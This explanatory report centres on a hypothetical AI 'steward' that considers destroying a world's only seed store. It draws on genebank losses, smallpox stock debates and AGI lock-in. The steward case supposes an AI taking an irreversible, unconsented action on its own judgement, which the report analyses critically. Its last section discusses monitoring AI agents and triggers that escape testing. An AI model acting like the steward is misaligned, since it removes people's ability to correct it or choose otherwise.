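# Irreversible Action by a Single AI over a Whole World: Destroyed Seed Stores and Lock-in from One Decision

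## What is an irreversible act by one AI over a whole world?

An act is irreversible if no one can afterwards restore the earlier state, or an equivalent, without unbearable sacrifice. Burning the only copy of a manuscript is an example. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have studied such acts mainly in connection with the environment, where the usual examples are the extinction of a species and the melting of the Greenland ice sheet.

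Irreversible action has become a concern in artificial intelligence because developers now build agents that act through software tools as well as producing text. A user can notice a chatbot's bad advice and ignore it, but an agent's error can delete a record or trigger a payment. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that this is a different kind of failure, not just a more severe one. They add that in a task with many steps, an early action like this also limits which corrections are possible later. In the extreme case, an AI with power over a whole world acts on its own long-term judgement and takes a step that nobody can reverse.

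### The seed-store case

A thought experiment makes the problem concrete. No such world exists, and no AI holds such a position.

Suppose that an AI, the steward, runs a settled world. One building there holds the only stored seeds, embryos and tissue samples from plants and animals that live nowhere else on that world. The steward means well and is working properly. After careful reasoning, it concludes that releasing this life would do more harm than good over the long run, mainly because so many of the wild animals born as a result would suffer. It could destroy the store tonight, but the inhabitants have not agreed to this, and the decision could wait until next year.

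The steward can release the life, leave it in the store, or destroy the store. Its argument is about release. If release would do harm, that is a reason not to release the life, but leaving the store shut avoids the harm just as well as destroying it, unless someone else would one day open it. The case for destruction therefore also depends on a forecast about the people or AIs who could later decide what to do with the store. The steward has to believe that they would choose badly and that it should stop them from choosing at all.

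Release can be very hard to undo too. Australia had virtually no wild rabbits in 1859, when the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England to hunt. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount how the population then exploded and ruined large areas of farmland. A steward that worries about finality therefore has good reason not to rush a release. But if it leaves the store shut, later deciders can still release the life, keep waiting, or destroy it themselves, whereas destroying the store now would take that choice away from everyone else.

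### Why the trivial sense does not matter

An old objection to the idea of irreversibility is that time runs in one direction, so every loss is permanent. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and never gets that afternoon back. By this reasoning, a steward that waits until morning has also done something irreversible, because it has used up a night, and a defender of destruction could claim that waiting and destroying are on a par.

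Waiting and a fire are not equally irreversible, because a night of waiting leaves all three courses open the next morning and a fire leaves none. Sunstein traces the puzzle to how we describe acts. If we describe any act narrowly enough, as exactly what it was at that moment, it is irreversible by definition. An act is reversible in the sense that matters if people can get back to a state that serves them as the old one did.

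Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, turn this into a requirement. A useful definition must not make every change irreversible, and it must not make every change reversible either, on the ground that unlimited time and money could undo anything. On their own definition a change is irreversible *for a party* under three conditions:

- The effects will probably last for that party's lifetime or longer.
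- The party has no means of undoing them and cannot acquire any.
- The change destroys something that the party has reason to regard as having no substitute, or creates something that it has reason to regard as having no functional equivalent.

Burning the store meets all three conditions for the inhabitants of the steward's world. The third condition depends on what people value. Someone who wants a grass to hold the soil on a hillside may accept another species, while someone who values that grass for itself will accept no substitute. Compensation is also different from a substitute. Pols and Romijn borrow an example in which a loaf of bread makes up for the loss of a glass of water but doesn't do what the water would have done. Similarly, if a steward burned the seeds and built the inhabitants a museum, the museum might compensate them but would not replace the seeds.

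It matters that the act covers a whole world because an act is irreversible "for a party". A new law can be irreversible for one citizen and easily reversible for the government. The 99-year land leases that Tanzania granted to foreign investors may be reversible for the country, but not for a smallholder farmer, who will not outlive them. Pols and Romijn call such changes locally irreversible and reserve "universally irreversible" for changes that all of humanity together could not undo. The fire would be a local disaster if a neighbouring world kept the same species and could send seed, but there is no such world in the seed-store case.

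Their account also requires a fairly stable starting point. Suppose the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and killing the tigers is the only way to save them. Something irreversible happens whatever we do, so we cannot choose on the basis of irreversibility alone. The same would hold for a steward whose freezers were about to fail beyond repair. Irreversibility counts against destroying the seed store because the store is in good order and would otherwise survive.

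A temporary action can also cause a permanent loss while leaving future options open. US environmental law asks agencies to report both "irreversible" and "irretrievable" commitments of resources. *Irreversible and Irretrievable Commitment of Resources* (2020), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, defines "irreversible" as the loss of future options. If someone uses farmland for another purpose for a while, the crops that would have grown there are irretrievable, but the action is not irreversible, because farming can resume. Similarly, if the steward locks the store for ten years, the inhabitants lose whatever they might have grown from it in that time, but they can use the store again afterwards.

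The literature review *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility* reports that 74.7 per cent of the environmental and ecological research articles that made substantive use of the terms did not explicitly define them. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. Sunstein explains that in economics, an irreversible investment is money that the investor cannot recover. The cost of building the seed store was irreversible in that sense, but this is no cause for concern.

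### Four classes of action

Many actions fall between reading a label and burning a building. Sunstein suggests that irreversibility may be a continuum, and that the useful question is how much it would take to reverse an effect. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides that continuum into four classes, sorting AI agents' actions by what it takes to undo them. The paper deals with users who change their minds while an agent is halfway through a job. Its idea comes from database engineering, where lengthy transactions have long needed a plan for backing out. The classes below, and what it takes to undo the actions in each, follow the paper, but the seed store examples are new.

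| Class | What defines it | Example from the seed store | If the inhabitants then object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action does not change the world | The steward reads the catalogue | There is nothing to undo |
| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | The steward locks the vault | It unlocks the vault, at little cost |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a remedy leads to an acceptable state | The steward uses up part of a seed sample in a test | It grows plants from the rest and harvests new seed, at a cost it cannot avoid |
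| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or its cost is prohibitive | The steward burns the store | Nothing it does can fully meet their wishes |

An action *a* belongs to the second class, reversible actions, if there is an action *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, which means that doing *a* and then its inverse leaves the world exactly as it was. The formula for the first class, harmless actions, is exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), which means that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. This formula is too broad, because burning the store also satisfies it, since there would be nothing left for a second fire to burn. Only the verbal condition that the action leaves the world unchanged excludes burning the store from the harmless class.

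Zhai and colleagues prove that the costs in the last column are unavoidable. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so it clarifies the classes more than it adds to what we know about them. Its main use is to show that greater capability does not help once the act is done. A better planner cannot unsend an email, and a more capable model cannot reverse a payment that has settled. By the same reasoning, a steward far wiser than any human could use its intelligence before a seed store burned, but afterward it would be no better than a human at getting a seedling out of the ash.

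When we apply this scheme to a whole world, we should remember that an action's class depends on its surroundings. Zhai and colleagues give deleting unique data without a backup as one example of an irreversible action. With a backup, the same deletion would be a nuisance. Similarly, burning a seed store would be compensable if a second store existed.

Their summary measure, the reversibility ratio, also calls for caution. It is the share of an agent's available tools that fall into the first two classes. It suits the office tasks in their experiments, such as planning an event or arranging travel, but it counts every tool equally. A steward with ninety-nine tools in the first two classes and one furnace would score 0.99, and could still use the furnace to destroy everything in the store.

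### Irreversible, unilateral and mistaken

A unilateral act is one that an agent takes on its own judgement, without the agreement of others affected by it. A mistaken act, as the term is used here, is one that turns out worse than something else the agent could have done. People who object to the steward's plan tend to object all at once that it is irreversible, unilateral and mistaken. An act can have any one of these properties without the other two.

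Sunstein uses the loss of a wisdom tooth to show that irreversibility is not in itself a reason for special precautions, since the change must also be for the worse and reasonably large. If a patient and a dentist agree to remove a diseased tooth, the loss is permanent, but both consented and the decision was a good one. Pols and Romijn point out that an irreversible change may even be an improvement, as education usually is.

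An act can also be unilateral without being irreversible. A sensor in the store detects smoke at night, and the steward seals the vault without asking anyone. It reopens the vault in the morning, when the fire is out. The steward was right to act alone, and the inhabitants lost only a night's access.

Suppose the steward and the inhabitants agree to renumber the catalogue. The new system confuses everybody, and within a month they go back to the old one. This is a recoverable mistake, meaning an error that someone can notice and put right while what matters still exists. It would not have been recoverable if the new numbers had led a technician to throw out the wrong trays, or if nobody had ever noticed the confusion.

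Real cases can have several of these properties at once, and people sometimes disagree about which ones apply. Austin's release of rabbits was both unilateral and mistaken. The physicist Joseph Rotblat's disclosure is harder to classify. In 1939 he realised that uranium fission could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell no one. When war came, he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set the British atomic bomb project in motion. He could not take back what he had told them. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, but Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the disclosure was a mistake.

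Bostrom and colleagues focus on groups in which any member can act alone, and argue that even well-meaning members will act too often. They add that the problem persists in a milder form when others can undo the act, because undoing it wastes resources and may start a tug-of-war. This does not mean that people who act alone are usually wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay in reply, cites a concession in the original paper as an admission that history does not support the case for restraint.

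The steward's plan is certainly irreversible and unilateral, but the steward and its critics would disagree about whether it is mistaken. The critics can object without winning that argument. They can grant that release might be a disaster and still complain that, if the steward has made an error, nobody will be able to correct it, and that the steward never asked the people who will have to live with the result. The steward could be entirely right about release and still have no good answer to the second complaint.

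Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world is very likely to persist for a very long time, whatever people later come to want. An irreversible act is an event that may or may not lead to lock-in. The dentist's patient has locked in nothing that matters to anyone else, but a world that loses its seed store may never regain the species kept there.

The case raises factual questions about what would burn along with the store, how much of it anyone could rebuild, and how existing AI agents behave when they reach a step they cannot undo. The steward believes it can see far enough ahead to remove a choice permanently, so we also need to know how one decision could bind everyone who comes later, what waiting would be worth, and whether any forecast deserves that much trust. Burning the store may be right in some circumstances, and the report has to look for them. The people around the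 steward might correct it if they learn of the plan in time, or they might have designed the store and the steward so that no single decision could be final.

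## What is lost when stored seeds and samples are destroyed?

A stored seed is alive, and even in a good freezer it slowly uses up its reserves and eventually dies. A genebank, an institution that stores seeds or other living samples, can only delay this. Its staff dry the seeds, seal them in foil packets and keep them cold. Every few years they try to germinate some seeds from a packet. When too few come up, they sow some of the remaining seeds, let the plants set seed and freeze the new harvest. Genebanks call this last step regeneration and each separately catalogued sample an accession.

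Regrowing stored seed is a never-ending job and easy to do badly. An accession of a traditional farmers' variety is usually a small population of plants that differ from one another. If staff regrow it from a handful of seeds, they lose the rarer types. If pollen blows in from the next plot, they harvest a cross between two accessions and may not notice. No one knows exactly how long the seeds of most crops last in the freezer. *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, an account of the Arctic store run by NordGen, the Nordic countries' joint genebank, describes a germination experiment that should last a hundred years. Staff placed the experiment's last samples in 2025.

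A steward that locked the store and stopped testing and regrowing the seeds would also destroy them, but this would take decades, leaving time for somebody to object.

Other samples need more elaborate care. Cacao and mango seeds die if dried and frozen. Growers multiply potatoes and bananas from pieces of the plant, so collections keep them as plantlets in glass tubes or as shoot tips in liquid nitrogen. Liquid nitrogen also preserves animal embryos and tissue, but the animals in the seed-store case exist only in the store, so no female of the same species can carry a thawed embryo. The inhabitants would need a closely related animal or an artificial womb, and they may have neither. The animal samples might be useless to them today but valuable in fifty years if the freezers keep running.

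### What a genome sequence can replace

A steward might offer, as a compromise, to sequence the full genome of everything in the store, give the files to the inhabitants, and then burn the samples. A genome sequence records the order of the chemical letters in an organism's DNA. With it, researchers can identify a species, trace its ancestry and compare it with its relatives. They can sometimes copy a gene from the record into a living plant. For example, if a lost wheat variety resisted a fungus, and researchers had sequenced it and knew which stretch of DNA gave the resistance, they could try to add that stretch to modern wheat.

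It is hard to tell which stretch of DNA is the useful one. Breeders usually find resistance by growing many accessions in an infected field and seeing which survive. Once the plants are gone, nobody can run that trial to help locate the useful gene among billions of letters of sequence. A sequence taken from one plant also misses any variants found only in the other seeds in the packet.

A DNA sequence alone cannot restore a plant, because DNA works only inside a cell, and every plant or animal cell so far has come from another cell. In 2010 Craig Venter's institute announced a bacterium that ran on a chemically made genome, but its researchers had to put that genome into a living cell of a closely related species. That genome was about a million letters long, while bread wheat's is about sixteen billion. In 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire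 wolf, an extinct predator. It had edited a small number of genes in cells from living grey wolves and used dogs to carry the pups. Whether or not those animals count as dire wolves, the project started from a living relative, and many of the species stored on the steward's world may have none.

Viruses are an exception. A virus has no cell of its own and takes over the cells of its host. Its genome is small, so the written record comes much closer to replacing the sample. This is important to the smallpox argument below.

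Samples also depend on their records. A living seed with no label may still grow, but nobody knows what it is, where it came from or which other seeds it belongs with. NordGen now prints the data for each box of seeds on strips of film and attaches them to the box, so that the record stays with the sample if a database fails.

### A vault full of duplicates

The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which Norway opened in 2008, holds the world's largest reserve of backup seed inside a mountain on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen. The vault keeps the seeds at −18°C. The surrounding rock naturally stays at −3 or −4°C, so the seeds would warm only gradually if the cooling plant failed.

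The Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026) put the vault's total at 1,401,285 samples on 17 June 2026, after its 70th deposit. That deposit brought 15,387 samples from 11 genebanks, including 6,000 from South Korea, 53 from an American network of amateur seed savers, and the first from Burkina Faso and Niger. Another 21 genebanks deposited more than 16,000 samples on 13 October. Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) gives the new total only as "more than 1.4 million", but adding the two figures gives a little over 1,417,000, if nobody withdrew any samples in between. Many genebanks hold similar material, so the number of distinct varieties is lower than the number of samples.

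The Svalbard vault stores duplicates of seeds that genebanks keep in their main collections at home, and storage is free. NordGen explains that the depositor still owns the seeds and that nobody else may withdraw them, so a plant breeder who wants a particular barley has to ask the genebank that collected it. Norway owns the building but has no right to hand out, sell or plant the seeds.

This arrangement makes it easier for governments that distrust one another to share the vault. It also means the vault protects only what someone chose to send and had time to send.

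### Aleppo, 2011 to 2019

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) made the first withdrawal from the vault seven years after it opened. ICARDA had its headquarters at Tel Hadia, outside Aleppo in Syria. Its genebank held 141,052 accessions, including the largest collection of crop diversity from the Fertile Crescent, where farmers first grew wheat and barley. ICARDA was one of the vault's first depositors and had sent it more than 100,000 duplicates by the time war broke out in 2011.

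Crop Trust's *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard* (2020), published by the fund that helps pay for the world's main genebanks, reports that most of the staff left in 2012. A few Syrian employees stayed, and by 2014 they had packed and shipped another 14,363 accessions to the Arctic. They sent 13,939 more to the national genebank in Turkey. By ICARDA's count, 116,476 accessions had reached Svalbard by the time the deposits stopped. In 2015 the centre gave up running the Aleppo genebank and decided to start again in Lebanon and Morocco.

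It took its seeds back in three batches:

| Withdrawal | Samples |
|---|---|
| September 2015 | 38,073 |
| September 2017 | 52,451 |
| August or September 2019 | 24,049 |

The first figure comes from Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco* and the second from Crop Trust's *More Than 50,000 Seeds Withdrawn from Seed Vault* (2017). ICARDA gives the third and says that by then it had retrieved all its deposited samples, but the three batches total about 1,900 fewer samples than it deposited.

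Many of these packets held the only accessible seed of their kind until someone regrew it, and they were travelling by commercial airline. Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished* records that the last 36 boxes flew out through Oslo. Thirty-one boxes of wheat and barley went to Morocco, five boxes of clover, pea, grasses and other fodder plants went to Lebanon, and all of them arrived. Withdrawing the seeds in stages had kept part of the collection in the vault while staff checked whether the earlier batches would grow.

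The seeds did grow, and since 2016 ICARDA has regenerated more than 30,000 samples a year. By August 2019 it had returned fresh seed of 42,729 accessions to the vault. Crop Trust still expected the rebuilding to continue until at least 2030, depending on funding. In Zhai and colleagues' terms, the loss of the Aleppo genebank was compensable, because about fifteen years of field work could remedy it.

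Crop Trust counts 1,657 accessions permanently lost to the war, a little over one per cent of the collection, because nobody held copies of them. About 9,000 others had gone neither to Svalbard nor to Turkey, and these must have survived because some other institution held copies. Plants similar to the lost ones may still grow in a field in Syria or Iraq, or be stored in another freezer under another name. But farmers had stopped growing some of the varieties kept at Tel Hadia, and where a lost accession was one of these, its packet held the last seed of that variety.

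### Sudan and Ukraine

In Sudan the attack came faster, and fewer duplicates were stored abroad. The national genebank in Wad Medani held more than 17,000 accessions, most of them farmers' varieties of crops such as sorghum and millet. In December 2023, eight months into the civil war, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces took the city and the genebank's staff fled. The staff returned after the army recaptured the city in January 2025. Crop Trust's *Sudan’s National Genebank Begins Rebuilding as Famine Threatens* (2025) reports that looters had taken the deep freezers, torn open the foil pouches and left seed all over the floor.

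The looters seem to have wanted the equipment. Middle East Eye's *From el-Obeid to the Arctic* reports that the computers and servers were also gone, so the collection had lost its records along with its cold storage. Some of the seed on the floor may have been alive, but with the packets open and the records missing, sorghum from one village looked much like sorghum from another.

Six months later, Sudanese officials accused the paramilitaries of looting more than 17,000 plant strains and 33 refrigerators, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan officials say RSF looted 17,000 plant gene strains* (2025). That figure matches the size of the whole collection, but the number of varieties Sudan has permanently lost is almost certainly much lower, because a smaller genebank in the city of El-Obeid held copies of most of the material.

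El-Obeid was under threat too. The staff who gathered there installed solar panels to keep the freezers running and prepared more than 2,000 samples to send abroad. The genebank's director, Ali Zakaria Babiker, told Middle East Eye that a truck driver hid the boxes under other goods so that soldiers at checkpoints would not find them. No genebank employee travelled with him, as that might have drawn attention. He spent more than ten days on back roads to Port Sudan, where the ordinary postal service was still working and took three boxes of seed for Norway. Some packets arrived in poor condition, which probably explains why only 1,884 samples went into the vault on 25 February 2025. NordGen kept the others. Sudan sent another 982 samples in June 2026.

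Middle East Eye estimates that the mission would leave more than a quarter of the national collection safe in Svalbard, a share that must include earlier deposits. For the rest, Sudan depends on El-Obeid and on whatever the staff can save from the floor at Wad Medani. The staff were still assessing the damage in 2025. They planned to test which seeds would germinate before sowing any. They also needed new freezers, and power cuts often lasted more than twelve hours a day.

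Ukraine has had longer to prepare. Its national collection has over 154,300 samples, and during the war a European-funded project moved 51,000 of them to the west of the country, where a permanent backup centre opened at the end of 2025. The October 2026 delivery to Svalbard included 773 Ukrainian samples from ten crops, or half a per cent of the collection. They were the first Ukraine had sent since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault* reports that about ten per cent of the collection has been transferred so far.

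### Why some losses were final

Aleppo lost a far larger genebank than Sudan did, but the world lost very little as a result. Whether a loss was permanent depended on whether a living duplicate already existed somewhere the war could not reach, and hardly at all on how much was destroyed. In Syria, 1,657 accessions had no such duplicate, so ICARDA could not recover them later.

A duplicate also had to be usable. People had to know what was in the packet and have the land, water, skilled staff and several seasons needed to multiply it. ICARDA had two host countries and outside money. Sudan's genebank has a backup but lacks freezers, and if it can't regrow the saved seeds before they die, a loss that looked recoverable will become permanent.

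Warning time also mattered. The Aleppo staff had about three years between the start of the war and their last shipment, which they used to make more copies. Their colleagues in Sudan had eight months and did not expect the fighting to reach Wad Medani. When disaster strikes without warning, the only copies that help are those someone had already made without an urgent reason. African Farming's *African and Asian nations make landmark deposits* mentions seed stocks in the Philippines that typhoons and fires destroyed. Partners from that country have since brought seeds to Svalbard to protect later collections, but this cannot restore the stocks already lost.

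The steward is a worse threat than any of these. Armies and typhoons destroy seed stores by accident, so they leave some samples intact. The looters in Wad Medani did not go on to El-Obeid to destroy the duplicates there. An agent that wanted the species gone, knew where every sample was kept and ran the whole world would look for the duplicates too. Duplicates protect well against misfortune, and a later section covers whether shared custody could also protect them from the steward.

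### The last smallpox virus

Any loss of a wheat line in Aleppo was unintended, but governments have argued publicly for decades over whether to deliberately destroy the last known samples of variola, the virus that causes smallpox. This is the only such debate they have had.

The severe form of smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it. The World Health Organization (WHO) led a vaccination campaign that eliminated the virus country by country. The last person to catch it naturally, a Somali hospital cook named Ali Maow Maalin, fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. A year later the virus killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England. In May 1980 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's decision-making body, declared the disease eradicated.

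Laboratories still held smallpox virus in their freezers. The WHO asked them to destroy their samples or hand them over, and by the mid-1980s two official repositories remained. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta. The other was at an institute in Moscow until 1994, when Russia moved its stock to the Vector laboratory in Siberia. An expert committee and then the World Health Assembly set a series of dates for destroying both stocks.

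| Decision | What it provided for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Destruction by the end of 1993, after scientists had sequenced the virus | Experts disagreed, and the date passed |
| 1994 | Destruction in June 1995 | The WHO's executive board put it off |
| 1996 | Destruction in June 1999 | The assembly allowed the stocks to remain until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Destruction once essential research was complete, with no date | The research continued |
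| 2011 | The stocks should still go, with a new discussion in 2014 | The assembly has set no date since |

As of October 2026, neither the United States nor Russia has announced that it has destroyed its stock of smallpox virus, although the World Health Assembly still holds that the stocks should eventually be destroyed.

The first argument for destroying the smallpox samples is that the virus could escape by accident. Janet Parker died because a laboratory held it. Most countries stopped routine vaccination around 1980, so an escape today would reach a population with far less immunity than hers had. Destroying the samples would make an escape from them impossible. The usual vaccine contains a different, milder virus, so doctors don't need variola to make it. Supporters also argued that once scientists had the virus's genetic sequence, they would have most of what they could learn from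 the samples. They hoped, too, that if no government were allowed to hold the virus, anyone caught with it would have no innocent explanation.

Those who want to keep the smallpox virus answer that the two official stocks may not be the only ones. In the 1990s Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet germ-weapons programme, disclosed that the programme had prepared smallpox as a weapon after eradication, and nobody can be sure where all of that material went. In 2014 a worker clearing a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s. In an outbreak, doctors would want drugs and vaccines tested against the real virus. Scientists used the stocks in this work, and American regulators approved two drugs for smallpox, in 2018 and 2021. Finally, those who want to keep the virus argue that a government that keeps it this year can still destroy it next year,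 which is also the argument for leaving the seed store shut.

Each approved drug has also weakened the case for keeping the virus by completing part of the research that had justified delaying destruction. For some years, the WHO's advisers have seen little further need for live virus in developing vaccines or diagnostic tests, and the case for keeping it has rested mainly on drugs. Supporters of destruction complain that the "temporary" delay has lasted more than thirty years and that scientists can always think of one more experiment, and I find this hard to dismiss.

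Postponing the destruction of the virus with no intention of ever destroying it is a decision to keep it, and every year it is kept carries some risk of an escape. Weighing that risk against the value of keeping the choice open is left for later.

### What changed when a virus could be rebuilt

Under the 1990 plan, scientists would sequence the virus, publish the sequence, and then destroy the virus, on the assumption that the sequence was harmless. They had published complete genomes by 1994, and nobody can withdraw them now.

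Over the following decades, the smallpox virus's genetic sequence proved less harmless than it had looked. Researchers re-created other viruses from genetic information, starting with polio in 2002, and in 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had done the same with horsepox, a relative of smallpox. WHO rules still forbid re-creating variola, the smallpox virus, and doing so would take rare skill, but this work showed that it was possible in principle. A WHO advisory group had already concluded in 2015 that the possibility of re-creating the virus could never be eliminated entirely.

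This weakened both sides of the argument. Destroying the two stocks would still prevent an escape or theft from Atlanta or Siberia, but it could no longer guarantee a world without smallpox. People who feared an irreversible mistake also had less to fear, because a later generation that badly needed the live virus could probably make it again. Scientists would still lose something, because the repositories hold hundreds of samples from different outbreaks and only some of them have been fully sequenced.

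Destroying stored samples can become more or less reversible over time, even if the samples themselves don't change. In 1980, burning the last known samples of variola, the smallpox virus, would have been practically irreversible unless someone held secret stocks. Forty years later, others could probably have recreated the virus, though with great effort.

### Rinderpest

Rinderpest, or cattle plague, is the only other disease that people have eradicated. In the 1890s it killed most of the cattle in large parts of Africa and caused famine among the people who depended on them. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health declared it eradicated in 2011. Their members agreed that laboratories should destroy any remaining virus or move it to a few approved sites.

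In 2019 the Pirbright Institute, a British animal-disease laboratory, sequenced the samples in its large rinderpest archive and then destroyed them. The smallpox committee had made much the same plan in 1990, but that plan was not completed.

Pirbright risked less by destroying its rinderpest samples than the laboratories in Atlanta or Siberia would have by destroying their smallpox. Approved laboratories in other countries still held rinderpest virus or vaccine, and a stock of vaccine remained available for an outbreak. Rinderpest does not infect people, and states had less reason to fear that a rival was hiding it as a weapon. The institute also had the genetic sequences in case anyone needed the virus again. The decision was easier in large part because much of what was destroyed could be replaced.

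Pirbright is a weak precedent for the steward's compromise of reading every genome and then burning the store. Pirbright destroyed a virus, which its record can largely replace, with the agreement of the bodies responsible and while others still held samples. The steward would be destroying plants and animals with no living relatives and no copies elsewhere. The inhabitants could learn a great deal about those species from its files, but they could not grow any of them.

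## How can one decision fix the future, when most mistakes can be repaired?

Most mistakes do little harm because somebody eventually stops them. Suppose a council brings in a bad tax that does 1 unit of harm a year, and each year there is a 10 per cent chance that voters repeal it. The tax is certain to do harm in its first year, has a 90 per cent chance of lasting into a second, an 81 per cent chance of lasting into a third, and so on. The expected total harm is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10 units. If nobody could ever repeal the tax, it would do 10,000 units of harm over 10,000 years.

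A remote chance of correction hardly helps. If the yearly chance of repeal were one in 10,000, the expected harm over the same period would still be about 6,300 units. But even a small chance that a decision is permanent can account for most of its expected harm. Suppose a decision has a 1 per cent chance of being permanent, and otherwise has the usual 10 per cent chance of being repaired each year. Its expected harm is about 110 units, and 100 of those come from the chance that it is permanent.

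The sum assumes that the harm stays the same size for ten thousand years, although people may adapt to a loss or forget it. It also applies to benefits, since a good change that nobody can undo lasts just as long. So the steward can't use it to decide whether to burn the store, but it does show why a small doubt about a permanent act deserves more weight than the same doubt about a tax, which can be repealed.

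### What counts as lock-in

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in by what happens to uncertainty. Lock-in of some feature of the world happens at a given time if two things are true:

- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, far fewer outcomes have any real probability.

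The probabilities are those assigned by an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still cannot predict the weather. On the evening before the fire, this observer would think that people might release the stored species in fifty years, keep them frozen for centuries or let them die through neglect. The next morning, the observer would consider extinction almost certain.

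The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier used "lock-in" for a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because its meaning depends on who is able to make the change. An AI that rules a country could easily relax a law at any moment, but if its designers built it never to want to, nobody should expect the law to change.

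They admit that their own definition has a drawback, because it treats a ruler who rashly fixes his favourite laws for ever the same as a thoughtful society that has finished arguing and is unlikely to change its mind. The definition used in this report since the first section distinguishes the two by including the words "whatever people later come to want". The thoughtful society would change course if its members came to want something else, so it has not locked anything in.

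### Destruction and enforcement

A decision can lock in a feature of the world by destroying the means of choosing otherwise. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes lock-in, where a past choice makes the alternatives unavailable, from ordinary path dependency, where past decisions only influence later ones, for example by making one option more expensive. Human extinction is the clearest case of lock-in, and it would last without anyone maintaining it. The same is true of a case that Finnveden and colleagues add, in which independent groups of settlers leave for the stars in different directions and can never again all coordinate.

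Even destruction may leave more of the future open than it seems to. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would build a civilisation while the Earth remained habitable. Similarly, if the store burned, the species in it would never live again, but that world could still have wild animals if its inhabitants let their livestock run wild.

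The other route to lock-in is enforcement, in which a self-sustaining arrangement keeps people from taking alternatives that remain physically possible. A ban on releasing animals would work this way if the officials who enforced it also chose and trained their successors. Force may play only a small part. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes institutions and values as a joint equilibrium in which each helps the other persist, and cites historical research tracing present differences in values to events whose institutional cause vanished long ago.

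In the seed-store case, one decision fixes the future through destruction. If the steward burns the store, the inhabitants can switch the steward off the next day, but the species will still be gone. The steward can cause this loss without lasting power, loyal successors or even a plan for afterwards.

Burning the store would need enforcement as well if anyone could bring samples from elsewhere or rebuild the species from records. The fire would then only delay the animals' return, and the steward would have to search ships and police laboratories for as long as anyone might want them back. Researchers have already rebuilt viruses related to smallpox, so destroying the official smallpox stocks would likewise need lasting rules on synthesis. The steward's aim of preventing wild animal suffering would also require enforcement if the inhabitants could stock the hills with other animals, because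 burning the store would not prevent that.

### How AI could make enforcement last

Rulers have often tried to fix the future by enforcement, but their arrangements have tended to collapse. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make such arrangements last. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument does not require AI to be smarter than people.

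To last, an institution must first preserve its goal. Written records do this badly because they leave too much out. Nobody can now work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a moral problem raised by modern technology, because they did not record enough of their views. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind that understood the goal and could answer questions about new cases. Keeping several digital copies also protects against decay. Suppose each copy of a file has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing an error at a given position. If a computer keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, it is about 0.001 per cent. More efficient error-correcting codes also exist.

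Such copying assumes that errors occur independently, but a meteor that hits a computer damages every copy inside it. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. The steward's goals would be much easier to preserve than the seeds in its store.

The institution also needs agents that carry out its stored goal faithfully. Making an AI pursue the goals its designers intend is called the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version. Human-level AI would be enough, and it could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid faster rivals. Its values would only have to be closer to its makers' values than those of many generations of human successors would be. If alignment fails altogether, Finnveden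 and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, rather than a return to the ordinary human world.

An AI that starts out faithful may drift as it learns, so the institution could regularly reset its agents to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently and compare their answers. Copies that had seen less of the world could supervise those that had seen more. Tests might still miss an AI that behaves badly only when it meets an input the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution could supervise the AI whenever such an input appears and read its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. An institution that feared drift above all could ban philosophy, or halt technical progress so that no new dilemmas arose.

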